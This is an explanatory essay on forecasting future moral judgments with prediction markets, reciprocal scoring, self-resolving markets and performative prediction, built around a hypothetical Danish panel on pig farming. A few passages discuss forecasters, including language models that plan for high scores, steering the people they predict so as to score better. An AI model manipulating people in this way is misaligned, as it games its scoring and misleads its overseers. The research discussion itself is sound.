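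Suppose Denmark remains stable enough to complete the panel in half of all possible futures, and the panel condemns pig farming in 80% of those. In the other half, which contain wars or economic collapse, people would condemn it only 20% of the time if they could go through the same two weeks. The overall probability of condemnation is then 50%, but the price is 80 cents because it reflects only the futures in which the panel is completed. The audit had a similar bias because opponents of the pig law were more likely to drop out, although it lost individual people rather than whole futures.

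Other rules give different prices:

| What a "yes" share pays if the panel never finishes | Price of "yes" |
|---|---|
| The purchase price back | 80 cents |
| Nothing | 40 cents |
| Half a dollar | 65 cents |

A payment of 20 cents would bring the price to 50, but the ministry could choose that figure only if it already knew what people in the unstable futures would endorse.

A second market, on whether the panel will finish, would help a little. The ministry would learn from it that the panel finishes in 50% of futures, and so says yes in 40% of all futures and no in 10%. The remaining 50% could go either way, so overall endorsement could be anywhere from 40% to 90%. More trading can't narrow this range, because no trader will ever win or lose money on what people in the unstable futures would have endorsed. If the ministry decided to care only about the stable futures, it would need a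 reason to think that stability improves people's judgment, rather than just making them richer and better able to do without pork.

### How accurate are long-range forecasts?

Old forecasts provide less evidence than one might expect. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* explains that many are too vague to judge. Others can't be checked because nobody reliably measures the relevant quantity anymore.

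*Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) examines forecasts that a total of 47 people made in 1988 and 1997. Both groups gave probabilities that various states would openly acquire nuclear weapons within 5, 10 and 25 years, and the 1997 group also forecast changes to national borders. By 2022 the researchers could score all the forecasts. They compared them with a formula that always gave the average frequency of such events, a figure nobody could have known in advance.

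| Average Brier penalty | 5 years | 10 years | 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, specialists | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Nuclear weapons, other forecasters | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Nuclear weapons, formula | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Borders, specialists | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders, other forecasters | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders, formula | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.17 |

Forecasts were less accurate over longer periods, but even at 25 years they were better than the formula. The nuclear specialists gave an average probability of 72% to cases in which a state acquired nuclear weapons within 25 years, and 9% to the others. Expertise made no difference to the accuracy of forecasts about borders.

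Tetlock and colleagues say they made the task easier for forecasters by choosing things that change slowly, in a fairly calm period of history. The samples were small, and forecasters spent only about a minute on each country. The results refute the claim that nobody can forecast 25 years ahead, but a sponsor can't tell from them whether considered moral opinion is more like nuclear proliferation, where specialists forecast better, or more like borders, where they didn't. It's also unclear from the results who would count as a specialist in moral opinion.

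Short-range accuracy might show whose long-range forecasts to trust. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) suggested pairing distant questions with indicators that resolve soon, though they accepted that the relevance of such indicators is debatable. For the pig question, one indicator might be pork sales in 2030. The tournament's results so far give this approach little support. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions have resolved. Participants' accuracy on these had almost no correlation with how large they thought the long-run risks were, so it can't yet help anyone choose between the optimists and the pessimists.

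Individual participants also did not forecast more accurately than a rule that assumed no change or one that extended the current trend. The median of their forecasts was much more accurate than the typical individual forecast, but it didn't beat the trend rule either. Some changes surprised nearly everyone. Superforecasters gave AI systems only a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and specialists gave them 8.6%, but the systems did reach it by then.

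Recent evidence from real-money markets covers much shorter periods. An analysis in Asterisk (2026) examined 6,797 Kalshi and Polymarket markets on potentially useful subjects. Markets with more trading were more accurate, but only among those that lasted at least 90 days, about a quarter of the sample. It measured accuracy no more than 90 days before settlement, so it can't show how accurate markets are decades ahead. The analysis also found that useful but unexciting subjects attract little money. Kalshi's weekly markets on COVID-19 cases and vaccinations averaged $8,000 each during the pandemic, and a question about a Danish panel in 2056 would probably attract less.

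### When the judges can change

The advertising, food prices and laws that the panel of 2056 grows up with may shape its judgment, so traders have to predict them too, whereas nothing that happened after 1997 could alter what counted as a nuclear test. Suppose there is a 50% chance that meat companies will run a long campaign portraying pig farming as kind. The panel would condemn pig farming with probability 0.8 without the campaign and 0.4 with it, so the price is 60 cents. A trader who learns that the companies have approved the campaign sells until the price falls to 40 cents, and she expects to make money because her forecast is better. But a minister who sees the price fall may conclude that the case against pig farming has weakened, when the only change is that the judges will have been exposed to the campaign. Separate markets for the futures with and without the campaign would show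 him prices of 40 and 80 cents, but he would still have to decide which panel was the better judge.

The meaning of the words in the question can also change. One of the tournament's questions asks whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters put the probability at 1% and specialists at 9%. They had to predict both what machines would be able to do and what Bostrom would by then mean by the term. Over thirty years, "keeping pigs for food" might come to include taking a few cells from a live pig and growing pork in a tank. The ministry can prevent that by describing a farm of 2026 in detail, including the floor space and the method of slaughter. It can't fix the meaning of "wrong" in the same way, because people in 2056 may reserve the word for serious crimes or apply it to any avoidable harm. If the ministry refunds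 the bets whenever the meaning has shifted, somebody has to decide when that has happened, and the price again covers only the futures in which the meaning is judged to have stayed the same.

Traders can also profit by changing people's minds. Dubious election polls like those Sempere and Lawsen describe can mislead bettors, but voters still settle the bets. In a market on moral opinion, a trader may be able to influence the people who settle it.

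Suppose she owns a million "yes" shares. Each percentage point she adds to the chance of a yes is worth $10,000 to her in 2056, which is about $2,300 today if the stakes earn nothing, but the full $10,000 if they earn 5%. Interest therefore gives traders more reason to correct a mistaken price, but it also gives her more reason to pay for a film about the suffering of pigs, whether or not the film is accurate. Under a chain of contracts, she can profit without persuading the panel, by convincing next year's traders that opinion is moving her way. People who own "no" shares have the opposite incentive, but their campaign needn't be any more honest than hers. The ministry could limit each trader to 10,000 shares, which would cut her gain to $100 per point. But an honest trader who discovered that a price of 50 cents should be 70 would then gain at most $2,000 in today's money.

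## Can later forecasts stand in for the missing answer?

The ministry could pay its forecasters now, without waiting until 2056, according to how close their forecasts come to other people's forecasts of what the panel would conclude. This is a kind of peer prediction, but the ministry chooses whose forecasts to compare with. It can pick people who have excellent records or have seen more evidence.

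### Two teams that predict each other

*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) takes the first approach. The sponsor recruits proven forecasters and divides them into two teams that can't communicate with each other. The closer a forecaster comes to the other team's median forecast, the more she earns. If she expects the other team to be careful and unbiased, her best guess at their median is her own best guess at the truth.

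In their example, three forecasters estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and they win a large prize only if all three give the same number. Each could answer 0 without thinking, 100 million after a quick web search, or 500 million after serious modelling. Any of these answers is an equilibrium if all three give it, because anyone who then changes her answer loses the prize.

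Now suppose at least one of them always does the modelling, and the others know this, even if they don't know who it is. Suppose also that everyone expects careful modelling to lead to the same number. Anyone who answers 0 or 100 million is then sure to lose, so the others do the modelling too if the prize is worth the effort.

This argument relies on the all-or-nothing prize. For practical use, Karger and colleagues recommend paying forecasters by squared distance from the other team's median. One diligent forecaster in a team of twelve can't move her team's median. If her eleven teammates answer 100 million, everyone on the opposite team earns most by answering 100 million. The sponsor therefore needs most of each team to be diligent. Karger and colleagues suggest recruiting people who value their reputation for rigour and requiring them to contribute visibly to team discussions.

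A forecaster may also ignore something she knows, such as the contents of an untranslated article, if she expects the other team to miss it. The proposed remedy is to use large teams. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that nobody finds it is only 0.5%. But whoever finds it must also convince her teammates, or the median won't move.

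### How accurate were the forecasts?

For their first study, Karger and colleagues recruited 1,479 people online in June 2021 and kept 1,284, dropping those who failed comprehension or attention checks, rushed, or gave impossible forecasts. Each person forecast ten quantities for 30 June, such as COVID-19 cases, oil prices and the temperature in Sydney, giving a central forecast and four other percentiles for each.

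The researchers randomly assigned people to three groups, each with five prizes of 100 dollars. In one group, the prizes would go to the people whose forecasts came closest to the real outcomes. In another, they would go to those who came closest to a panel of superforecasters. In the third, unscored group, the winners would be drawn by lot. The table gives squared errors relative to the unscored group's average, in standard deviations, so lower numbers are better.

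| Group | People | Median error, central forecasts | Median error, all five percentiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scored against outcomes | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Scored against superforecasters | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Not scored | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Superforecasters | 17 | −0.87 | −0.82 |

On the central forecasts, people scored against superforecasters did about as well as people scored against outcomes, and both groups did better than the unscored group. On the full set of percentiles, the group scored against outcomes did slightly but significantly better than the group scored against superforecasters.

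The conditions of the test favoured reciprocal scoring. The second group read in their instructions that superforecasters were very accurate, so the best way to win was to be accurate. The superforecasters were competing on accuracy, judged against real outcomes that were all known within a month. The experiment is good evidence that people forecast facts more accurately when they expect a comparison with experts, but it provides little evidence about two teams that have only each other's forecasts to go on.

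The second study did use two such teams. In the summer of 2020, about two dozen proven forecasters spent two weeks estimating how many Americans would die of COVID-19 that year, first with no sudden policy change and then under each of 13 options. The two teams ranked the policies similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.83. Together they expected a bundle of compulsory masks, free masks and a three-week stay-at-home order to save the most lives, more than 40,000. They expected a $20 billion vaccine prize to save almost none in 2020.

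Nobody can observe how many people would have died under the other policies. Later research supported the forecasters' view that banning large gatherings does little, but found weaker evidence for stay-at-home orders than their ranking implied. The forecast without a policy change is easier to check. Its median was about 280,000 deaths, and the official count for 2020 was just under 379,000. Forecasters can agree and share the same error, so the teams' agreement about the policies is not strong evidence that they were right.

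In an anonymous survey afterwards, 7 of 19 forecasters admitted they had sometimes reported forecasts that differed from their exact beliefs, by about 15% on average. Seven said one reason was that their own team's median was a good guide to the other team's, even if it was wrong. Four had expected the other team to be biased in a certain direction.

### A market that stops at random

Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, compare each forecaster with someone who has seen more evidence. In their *self-resolving market*, the market's own final forecast determines what early traders earn. Traders arrive one at a time, see all the earlier forecasts, and report a new one. After each report, the market stops with a fixed probability $\alpha$. The last $k$ traders receive a flat fee. An earlier trader who moved the forecast from $a$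 to $b$ receives

$$f\,\ln\frac{b}{a}+(1-f)\,\ln\frac{1-b}{1-a},$$

where $f$ is the final forecast. If she moves it from 0.5 to 0.7 and the market ends at 0.8, she earns 0.17. If it ends back at 0.5, she loses 0.09.

With $\alpha=0.02$ and $k=20$, the market collects 50 forecasts on average, and the final forecast has about a two-thirds chance of determining a given trader's pay. Traders can't wait until the last moment to set the final forecast, because nobody knows when the market will stop. Lehmann thinks "market" is the wrong word, because people deal only with an automatic counterparty, and describes the design as a sequential form of peer prediction.

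The flat fee keeps traders from profiting by misleading the people just after them. In an example from Srinivasan and colleagues, the forecast stands at 0.5 and the first trader's evidence should lower it to 0.49. With different evidence, she would have raised it to 0.99. The second trader knows almost nothing and believes and repeats whatever the first one reports. If the second trader's forecast determined the first one's pay, an honest 0.49 would earn her almost nothing, while a false 0.99 would earn her 0.64.

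### Why a better-informed trader can replace the answer

The reason more evidence helps is easiest to see when forecasters can't see each other's reports. Suppose the panel is initially as likely to say yes as no, and each piece of evidence points the right way 70% of the time. A forecaster whose one piece of evidence points to yes gives yes a probability of 0.7. If the ministry compares her report with that of an honest colleague who also has one piece, there is a 58% chance that he reports 0.7 and a 42% chance that he reports 0.3. His expected report is about 0.53, so she does best by reporting that instead of 0.7.

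| What the ministry compares her forecast with | Her best report |
|---|---|
| A colleague with 1 piece of evidence | 0.53 |
| A colleague with 5 pieces | 0.60 |
| A colleague with 20 pieces | 0.68 |
| The panel's real verdict | 0.70 |

If a forecaster's colleague has plenty of evidence, he will usually report a probability close to 1 if the answer is yes and close to 0 if it is no. Comparing her forecast with his is then almost the same as comparing it with the answer.

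In the self-resolving market, the final trader has also seen her report, so she might try to influence him. But if enough other traders come between them, their evidence outweighs whatever she told him. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that her expectation of an honest final forecast differs from her own belief by at most

$$\frac14\left(\frac{1-\eta}{\eta}-\frac{\eta}{1-\eta}\right)(1-\delta)^k .$$

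Here $k$ is the number of later traders whose evidence the final forecast includes, and $\eta$ is the smallest probability that any piece of evidence has under either answer. The quantity $\delta$ is larger when each piece better distinguishes yes from no. If the evidence points the right way 70% of the time, then $\eta=0.3$ and $1-\delta=2\sqrt{0.7\times0.3}\approx0.917$, and 45 later traders are enough to guarantee a gap of at most 0.01. At 55%, the same guarantee requires 461 traders.

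With enough later traders, honest reporting is an equilibrium. Traders all repeating the same forecast is also an equilibrium, though an uninformative one, and everyone after the first trader would then earn nothing from the score. Honesty is therefore the more attractive equilibrium as long as gathering evidence takes no effort. Srinivasan and colleagues leave to future work the case where gathering it does take effort.

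The proof assumes that traders are risk-neutral and share a common prior. It also assumes that their evidence is independent given the outcome, so once the answer is fixed, one trader's evidence reveals nothing more about another's. Finally, every trader must bring at least a minimum amount of information. The first three assumptions are standard in proofs that traders are honest in ordinary prediction markets, but an ordinary market still pays out on the real answer when the assumptions fail.

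### Do traders follow the facts or each other?

A simpler kind of self-resolving market pays everyone according to the closing price. John Maynard Keynes worried that stock market investors spend their time guessing what average opinion expects average opinion to be, and traders paid by the closing price could do the same. Lehmann calls a market that settles on its own price a bubble without a fundamental value.

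Ahlstrom-Vij and Williams (2018), in *Self-resolving information markets*, are more optimistic. They argue that traders need something to coordinate on, and that the question is the only thing they can all be expected to notice. Traders will therefore adopt a convention of betting on what they think the answer is.

To test this, Ahlstrom-Vij and Williams had six people trade for ten rounds on the share of black balls in an imaginary urn. Each round, the researchers randomly assigned three people to an ordinary market and three to a self-resolving one. Everyone received five samples from the urn, a minute apart, and the markets closed at a random moment one to two minutes after the last sample.

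The closing prices had an average squared error of 0.012 in the self-resolving markets and 0.033 in the ordinary ones. Most of the difference came from one round, in which 28% of the balls were black. The ordinary market closed at 72% and the self-resolving one at 24%. Without that round, the averages are 0.013 for the self-resolving markets and 0.014 for the ordinary ones.

Ahlstrom-Vij and Williams accept that the study was too small for statistical conclusions. Only four of the six participants could clearly explain afterwards how the two payment rules differed. The instructions also described the closing price as the market's judgment about the urn, which may have encouraged people to answer the question. The urn was also an easy case, because separate draws from it are independent once its contents are fixed, as Srinivasan and colleagues' proof requires. In a follow-up, Ahlstrom-Vij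 (2020) reports further experimental support for the face-value idea.

Lehmann describes another market, which researchers ran to predict which scientific findings would replicate. It was right about 75% of them. The replications took much longer than planned, so the researchers paid traders according to the final prices. The traders had expected the real results to settle their bets, which gave them the usual reasons to be honest, so this market doesn't show whether traders would be honest if they expected to be paid according to final prices. Srinivasan and colleagues say that experiments on their own design are the most important next step.

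Neither of these markets tested what happens when someone wants the forecast to be wrong. In *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets*, Peter McCluskey (2024) points out that if the closing price determines all payments, a manipulator can push the price in either direction, and other traders have no reliable reward for pushing it back. He thinks random stopping is an important improvement. He estimates that if $M$ of $N$ traders push the forecast the same way, they have an $M/N$ chance of distorting the final payments. If a meat company recruited ten of the fifty traders in the ministry's market, there would then be a 20% chance that the last trader was one of its recruits.

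The risk may be higher than that, because honest traders who mistake the company's reports for evidence will lower their forecasts too. The final forecast can then be wrong even if an honest trader makes it.

### What can later traders know about endorsement?

Suppose the ministry asks a self-resolving market whether Danes would, after two weeks of informed discussion, condemn keeping sows in stalls, but never runs the discussion. The last trader may have seen fifty forecasts, but neither she nor anyone before her has deliberated. She is better informed than the first trader only if the traders between them knew different things about how Danes deliberate. For example, one might have moderated citizens' juries and another talked to farmers who changed their minds.

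McCluskey expects a market to be pointless unless traders think later traders will know more, as with the question of how many angels fit on the head of a pin. Later traders could plausibly learn something about a two-week deliberation, but it is harder to see what they would learn about Jens's views after thirty years of study, beyond what earlier traders had guessed.

The traders' evidence may also overlap. Suppose they all rely on the same newspaper article about an earlier citizens' jury, and such articles favour the correct verdict 70% of the time. The correct forecast is 0.7 however many traders have read the article. But if each trader treats the earlier forecasts as independent evidence, the second moves the forecast to 0.84, the third to 0.93 and the fifth to 0.99. If a later trader leaves the forecast at 0.99 and the market then stops, everyone who raised it and isn't on the flat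 fee earns a profit. If the market settled on real panels instead, the verdict would go against these traders 30% of the time, and the fifth would then lose heavily.

Traders could make a similar mistake if they all judge by their own quick reactions to a photograph of a stall. The final forecast may then be a very accurate estimate of how Danes react to the photograph but a poor guide to what they would conclude after two weeks.

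There may not even be a settled answer. Perhaps Jens's verdict depends on who happens to sit next to him, so that he would approve in seven out of ten runs of the same procedure. More evidence should then bring the final forecast closer to 0.7, but never close to 0 or 1. The proof doesn't cover this case, because it requires the evidence to be independent given a yes or a no. The reasoning behind it might still hold, since later traders would gradually learn how likely Jens is to approve, and an early trader should expect their final forecast to equal her own belief on average.

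If the ministry hasn't specified the procedure, later traders may learn only which set of speakers earlier traders had in mind, and converge on that set even though no one has a reason to prefer it.

Srinivasan and colleagues suggest that a sponsor with enough trusted people could place them at the end of the market. The ministry could reserve those places for people who had been through the two weeks themselves. They would at least know how the discussion had changed their minds, but the ministry would be paying for deliberation again.

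### What if a real panel sometimes settles the market?

The ministry could run the market on every question and occasionally convene a panel to replace the final forecast. Lehmann mentions the related possibility of letting an ordinary market resolve itself if the outcome becomes hard to evaluate. The calculations below are a simple analysis of the mixture, not a published result.

Suppose that once the market stops, the ministry convenes a panel with probability 0.02 and puts its verdict, 1 or 0, in the payment formula in place of $f$. A trader believes that the panel would say yes with probability 0.7, but she expects the market to end at 0.5. If she can't influence the final forecast, her best report is

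$$0.02\times0.7+0.98\times0.5=0.504 .$$

In a random audit with the same 2% rate, she would report 0.7, because her pay on the other questions wouldn't depend on her report. Here, the ministry pays her on the other questions for matching the final forecast, and that incentive far outweighs the small chance of a panel. Even if the ministry paid fifty times as much whenever it convened a panel, she would report only about 0.60.

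The panels do make it harder for traders to settle on an empty convention. Suppose all the traders believe 0.7 and know that the others do too. Without panels, they could keep reporting 0.5 indefinitely. With a 2% chance of a panel, a trader who expects the others to report 0.5 does slightly better by reporting 0.504. If she expects everyone else to have worked this out, she should report about 0.508, and so on. The only shared report that nobody wants to change is 0.7. But each step of this reasoning closes only 2% of the remaining gap, so it takes about 35 steps to get halfway to 0.7.

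McCluskey thinks we can reasonably assume that traders are honest if there is some chance, possibly a very small one, that the truth will settle the market. On these numbers, a very small chance helps mainly when traders already expect one another to be honest. It also gives little reason for honesty to a trader who knows something nobody else will find out, because she still expects the final price to differ from her own estimate.

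A ministry that can afford a few panels would therefore usually do better to use them for a random audit and pay a flat fee on the other questions. The mixture's main advantage is that most traders' pay depends on their forecasts even when no panel meets, which may suit people who won't work for a small chance of a large payment.

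## What if the forecast changes the deliberation it predicts?

The schemes so far assume that the forecasts don't affect Jens because he doesn't hear them during his two weeks of deliberation. But a ministry that pays for forecasts will probably want to publish them, and a chatbot may tell Jens what he is likely to conclude. He would then deliberate with the prediction in mind.

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) introduced the term "performative prediction", also the title of their paper, for forecasts that change the probability of what they predict. In their example, a bank that expects a customer to default charges her a higher interest rate, which makes her more likely to default. A forecast can also make itself wrong, as when drivers hear that a route is the fastest and crowd onto it until it no longer is (*Dissecting Performative Prediction*, 2026).

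### A forecast that stays true once announced

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that reliable economic forecasting was impossible, because people would act on any forecast that carried authority. Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, replied in 1954 that a forecaster can allow for the reaction. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) retells their argument. If $f(p)$ is the chance that Jens approves of the pig law after hearing the forecast $p$, then the forecast is *self-consistent* when $f(p)=p$, so that it is still true once he has heard it. At least one such forecast exists if $f$ is continuous, meaning that a tiny change in the forecast never makes his chance of approving jump. The curve of $f$, drawn inside a square, starts on or above the diagonal where $f(p)=p$ and ends on or below it, so it must meet it somewhere.

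Suppose that announcing $p$ gives Jens a chance of approving of

$$f(p)=0.3+0.5p .$$

If he hears 0.2, he approves with probability 0.4, and if he hears 0.9, with probability 0.75. The only self-consistent forecast is 0.6.

A forecaster who doesn't know this formula could find 0.6 by trial. She announces 0.3 to a large group of people like Jens, and 45% approve. She announces 0.45 to a second group, and 52.5% approve. She announces 0.525 to a third, and 56.25% approve. Each round halves the distance to 60%. Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeatedly retraining a model on the outcomes it influences converges in a similar way if that influence is weak enough and the loss function meets certain conditions.

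If $f$ jumps, there may be no forecast to converge to. Suppose Jens approves with probability 0.8 if the forecast he hears is 0.5 or lower, and with probability 0.2 if it is higher. Any forecast he hears will then be wrong. Perdomo (2025) shows in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* that a forecaster can still pass a wide range of calibration tests by picking her forecasts partly at random. If she tells half of a large group of people like Jens 0.50 and the other half 0.51, about 50% of the whole group will approve, which matches her average forecast even though each person's chance of approving was either 80% or 20%.

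### A false forecast can get the best score

Now suppose the ministry scores the forecaster against Jens's verdict with the Brier score. Her expected penalty for announcing $p$ is

$$f(p)(1-p)^2+\bigl(1-f(p)\bigr)p^2 \;=\; f(p)-2p\,f(p)+p^2 \;=\; 0.3-0.1p .$$

The penalty falls steadily as $p$ rises, so she does best by announcing that Jens is certain to approve.

| Forecast announced | Chance that Jens then approves | Penalty for inaccuracy | Penalty for unpredictability | Total |
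|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.45 | 0.0225 | 0.2475 | 0.27 |
| 0.6 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 0.8 | 0.70 | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| 1.0 | 0.80 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |

The two middle columns show the two terms of the Brier penalty, inaccuracy $(p-f(p))^2$ and uncertainty $f(p)(1-f(p))$. She couldn't change the uncertainty term when her forecast had no influence, but now she can reduce it by making Jens easier to predict. Raising her forecast from 0.6 to 1 adds 0.04 to the inaccuracy term and subtracts 0.08 from the uncertainty term. The ministry gets a forecast that is 20 points too high, and Jens's probability of approving is 20 points higher than it would have been after the self-consistent forecast.

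Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call the two ways of improving a score *learning* and *steering*. A human forecaster may notice a chance to steer and take it. A language model trained only to fit past records has no direct incentive to steer, but *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) lists several ways one might come to do so. For example, the model might plan ahead for a high score, or its developers might keep whichever versions score best after deployment.

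### How large the distortion can be

Replacing the Brier score with another standard rule doesn't solve the problem. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) proves that, for every strictly proper rule, some response curves have only one self-consistent forecast, yet a different forecast scores better. This can happen even when people's reactions dampen the forecaster's influence, as Jens's do. The paper also shows that if a smooth response curve is drawn at random from a broad family, the best-scoring forecast has zero probability of being self-consistent, unless it is a forecast of complete certainty.

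The error does have a limit. Suppose that moving the forecast by one point moves Jens's chance of approving by at most $L$ points. For a yes/no question under the Brier score, their bound on the error of the best-scoring forecast $p$ comes to

$$|p-f(p)|\;\le\;L\,\bigl|p-\tfrac12\bigr| .$$

In the example, $L$ is 0.5 and $p$ is 1, so the error can't exceed 25 points. The actual error is 20 points. In the next table, the self-consistent forecast stays at 0.6 while the strength of the influence varies.

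| Effect on Jens of a 10-point rise in the forecast | Best-scoring forecast | Chance that he then approves |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| 2 points | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| 4 points | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| 5 points | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| 8 points | 1.00 | 0.92 |

A forecaster with little influence has little reason to misreport. In the last row her error shrinks again, to 8 points, because Jens's opinion now closely follows the forecast. But her forecast has raised his chance of approving from 60% to 92%, so a small error doesn't prove that she left his opinion unchanged.

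The direction of the reaction matters too. If Jens tends to rebel, so that $f(p)=0.9-0.5p$, the self-consistent forecast is again 0.6. The best-scoring forecast is 0.575, which leads him to approve 61% of the time. It is hard for her to steer him towards certainty because he moves away from whatever she says.

The logarithmic score does better than the Brier score in the original example because it penalizes false certainty heavily. The best report under it is about 0.82, and Jens then approves about 71% of the time. For yes/no questions, Oesterheld and colleagues show that a sponsor who knows the limit $L$ can design a rule that makes the error as small as she likes. But such a rule penalizes mistakes far more heavily at some probabilities than at others. With an exponential rule of the kind they use, reducing the error in Jens's case to one percentage point requires penalizing a mistake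 near 67% about 4,000 times as heavily as the same mistake near 50%. They prove that every rule with very small errors has a similar imbalance.

If Jens may also answer "undecided", this remedy fails too. With three or more possible answers, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small, and when the forecast's influence is weak, the unavoidable error grows at least in proportion to that influence. The team also simulated 948 random cases with five possible answers, using an equivalent of the Brier score. The average straight-line distance between the best-scoring forecast and the true probabilities, each treated as a list of five numbers, was 0.10. That is a substantial error, though real people may react quite differently from randomly generated response functions.

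Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, take another approach, which is to stop charging the forecaster for unpredictability. Suppose two randomly chosen Danes hear the same forecast $p$ and deliberate separately. Write $y_1$ and $y_2$ for their verdicts, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. With two verdicts, the penalty that Boeken and colleagues propose works out as

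$$(y_1-p)(y_2-p),$$

which averages $(f(p)-p)^2$, the inaccuracy term alone. If the two people disagree, the product is negative and the forecaster gains, which compensates her for a question that was hard to predict. In the example, a forecast of 1 now has an expected penalty of 0.04 and a forecast of 0.6 has none, so the self-consistent forecast is best.

The method needs at least two independent verdicts after the same forecast. If the question is about the share of Danes who would approve, a ministry can get these from two participants in different discussion groups, so they can't persuade each other. This doesn't work for a question about Jens, because he can hear the arguments for the first time only once.

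### Scoring forecasters against each other

Hudson's *joint scoring rules* remove the same incentive through competition. Each forecaster receives a proper score minus the average score of her rivals. If two forecasters predicted Jens's approval, each would earn the other's penalty minus her own. Suppose both report 0.6 and the ministry announces the average. If one of them switches to 1, the announcement rises to 0.8 and Jens's chance of approving rises to 0.7. Her expected penalty is then 0.30 and her rival's is 0.22, so she expects to lose 0.08. She has made Jens easier to predict, but her rival benefits from that as much as she does. In this example, 0.6 is each forecaster's best report whatever the other reports.

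Hudson's theorems concern forecasts that guide a choice. In his example, a hospital gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. Patients of a certain type have a 90% risk without the extra care and a 20% risk with it. A forecaster who wants the best score predicts exactly 70%, so these patients don't get the care, and most of them die. Asking for one forecast with extra care and another without it doesn't solve this, because she can claim that 95% would die even with the care. The hospital then withholds it and never tests her claim. Her expected Brier penalty is 0.09, compared with 0.16 if she had been honest.

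Suppose instead that two forecasters compete, and the hospital compares the most favourable forecast it has for each treatment. If both claim 95%, the hospital withholds the care and they tie. But either could do better by giving the true figure of 20%. The hospital would then provide the care, and the expected penalty would be 0.72 for the liar and 0.16 for the honest forecaster, who would win by 0.56. It is therefore not an equilibrium for both to lie.

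Hudson proves that with two or more forecasters, honesty is an equilibrium under this arrangement. In every equilibrium, the hospital picks the treatment it would prefer if it knew the truth, and forecasts about that treatment are honest. Forecasts about the rejected treatment may still be somewhat false. He also proves that among rules that treat all forecasters, actions and outcomes alike, only zero-sum ones of this form can give the guarantee. The proofs assume that all forecasters know the same true probabilities.

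He tested the idea in a small simulation with eight actions and eight outcomes, where a randomly generated neural network set the true probabilities. During training, he rewarded the models for influencing which action a simulated decision-maker took. Models trained on an ordinary score became accurate about the actions they steered the decision-maker towards but less accurate across all actions, and the decision-maker's results soon stopped improving. With zero-sum scores, both kinds of accuracy and the decision-maker's results improved.

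In a second experiment, Hudson started with models that had already learned to steer. Scoring two slightly different predictions from the same model against each other reduced the steering faster and further than removing the reward for it. This is some evidence that the method tolerates small disagreements between predictions, but it doesn't show what happens when one forecaster has spoken to Jens's sister and the other hasn't.

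Jens also differs from the patients because he reacts to the number itself. The hospital's forecast affects a patient only through the treatment, so once the treatment is fixed, the forecast doesn't influence the outcome. The ministry could ask competing forecasters what Jens would conclude if it showed him 10%, 60% or 90%, and they might answer honestly. It would then have to decide which number to show him, knowing roughly what each would lead him to think.

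### Why deliberation is especially exposed

In a deliberation, the person who hears the forecast also produces the outcome, whereas a disease forecast can change people's behaviour but not the virus itself. If a respected forecaster expects Jens to approve after hearing both sides, Jens may reasonably defer to the forecast, inferring that the arguments for approving are stronger, and stop looking for others. He may also take the forecast as his starting point and adjust it too little, or vote no to prove that nobody can predict him.

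In a group these reactions can reinforce one another. If a panel hears that 90% of its members will end up in favour, opponents may keep quiet, so the others hear fewer objections and come to approve. A forecast of 10% could silence supporters in the same way. The slope of 0.5 in Jens's formula is invented, but a ministry could estimate a real one by showing different forecasts to randomly chosen panels and comparing their verdicts.

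A curve that bends in this way can have several self-consistent forecasts. Oesterheld and colleagues give one for a newspaper that predicts whether a bank will suffer a run:

$$f(p)=p-1.5\,(p-0.1)(p-0.6)(p-0.9).$$

Suppose a randomly chosen member of a Danish panel responds to forecasts about the pig law according to the same curve. Then forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would all be accurate once announced, but each would describe a different settled opinion.

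| Forecast announced | Share who then approve | Penalty for inaccuracy | Expected Brier penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0 | 0.09 |
| 60% | 60% | 0 | 0.24 |
| 90% | 90% | 0 | 0.09 |

All three forecasts are exactly right, so accuracy gives no reason to prefer one. The full Brier penalty is the same for 10% and 90%, although one panel has rejected the law and the other has embraced it. The penalty is higher for 60%, but only because a divided public is harder to predict. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that under any strictly proper scoring rule, a self-consistent forecast that lies between others never scores best. Yet people who still disagree after two weeks may have thought just as carefully as people who agree.

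A forecaster willing to misreport would break the tie by announcing 100%, after which about 95% would approve. She would choose the high end only because this curve gives her a lower penalty there. A forecaster who keeps revising her forecast to match the latest panel would end up at 90% if she started at 65%, and at 10% if she started at 55%. At either point, she would see no sign of a mistake in her data. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare such stable points to echo chambers.

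Suppose, as an extreme case, that people defer completely to the forecast, so that $f(p)=p$. Every forecast is then self-consistent. A forecast of 50% is perfectly calibrated but has the worst possible expected Brier penalty, 0.25, while a forecast of 0% or 100% gets a perfect score. Perdomo proves more generally that a forecast can pass every calibration test and still explain none of the variation in what people do.

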